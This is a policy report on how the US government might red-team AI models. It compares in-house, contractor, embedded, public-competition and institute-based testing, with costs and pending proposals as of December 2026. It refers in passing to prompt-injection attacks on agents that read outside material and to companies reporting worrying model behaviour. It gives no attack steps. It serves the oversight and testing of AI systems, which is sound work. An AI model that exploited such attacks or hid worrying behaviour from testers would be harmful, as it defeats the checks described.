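| Option | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | Full access to weights, training data and records | They assess their employer's product and lack secret intelligence |
| Contractors | Specialist skills at short notice | They may also work for AI companies, and their knowledge can leave with them |
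| Embedded evaluators | A close view of unreleased models and internal practices | They depend on the company's consent |
| Public exercises | Many people inventing new attacks at low cost | They are unsuitable for secret systems |
| Larger existing institutes | Staff, software and agreements already in place | CAISI's evaluations are unclassified and its budget is small |

Embedded evaluators belong to an outside organisation but work inside an AI company, with much of the access an employee has. They can see whether the company ignored its own red team or tested a weaker version than the one it released, which a test of the finished model would not reveal. But the company usually decides what they may see and publish, and they can't test how a military unit has connected the model to its own files. They would give a government team good evidence but would not adequately replace one.

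Public exercises are most useful for producing ideas for attacks. The Gray Swan competition gave CAISI and UK AISI thousands of successful attacks for $40,000 in prizes, not counting the organisers' other costs. A government team could turn those attacks into tests for classified systems without revealing anything about the systems.

Contractors suit work that comes in bursts, such as testing a major new model or running a week of exercises on a test range. The contract should give the government the attack records and software so that the next contractor doesn't have to start again. It should also require the contractor to disclose any work it does for the companies whose systems it tests.

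Expanding existing institutes seems the best starting point for a permanent capability. CAISI could test commercial models, with money and legal protection from Congress, while a small cleared team in the defence department tested classified systems with the same software and its own intelligence. FAS estimates that an expanded CAISI would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, compared with CAISI's current budget of up to $10 million. That is a big increase, but in 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. Running the expanded CAISI for a year would cost 8% to 19% of the contracts' combined maximum value.

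The cleared team could start by testing agents that read outside material, because the threat there is clear and software can usually check whether an attack worked. If the team's searches found no more than the developers' own tests and its intelligence led to no new attacks, Congress would have good reason not to expand the team.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

MITRE made the most far-reaching proposal on purchasing in a 2024 memo. It called for independent red-teaming of high-risk AI before any federal agency buys it, continued testing while the AI is in use, public reports where appropriate, and a national centre to share findings. MITRE wanted the next administration to order agencies to begin within six months. The administration's main policy on testing advanced models, the June 2026 order, instead relies on companies to volunteer. MITRE has a stake in the matter,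 since Liu lists one of its centres among those that could do independent assessments.

The FAS plan for CAISI is also far from complete. FAS wanted the centre fully operating by early 2027, with a director who could warn the president directly about urgent AI threats. It also suggested studying whether the centre needs legal powers to demand information and access to models. CAISI's budget makes the 2027 date unrealistic, and even the $20 million a year in the House bill would be less than a third of the lowest FAS estimate.

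The FAS memo on defence calls for the Pentagon's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to red-team models before purchase, using classified knowledge of threats. The memo proposes adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research. The Pentagon's request for an evaluation harness is a step in the same direction, but the harness would be software rather than a permanent team of attackers.

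Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million. Those companies would have to disclose their security practices, who can access the model weights, and any worrying behaviour by their models, and confirm this information at least every 90 days. They would have to report thefts of weights and similar incidents within 72 hours, and serious weaknesses in a model within seven days.

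The bill would give government testers information about where to look, but it would not create a test team or give anyone power to order a repair. Companies could also report only the weaknesses they had discovered. In October 2026, Vincent described the bill as a proposal. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to act without waiting for a new law. Their letter appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, published on 13 October. They want CAISI to have enough money and expertise to keep up with advanced models. They also want the Energy Department's national laboratories to be able to test for serious security risks, and qualified outside testers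 to add to the government's work. The laboratories would bring nuclear expertise and secure facilities that CAISI lacks.

The letter does not oblige the administration to do anything. Cantwell had released principles for AI legislation a week earlier that also included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO tests, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans to devote one of her first hearings to AI risks.
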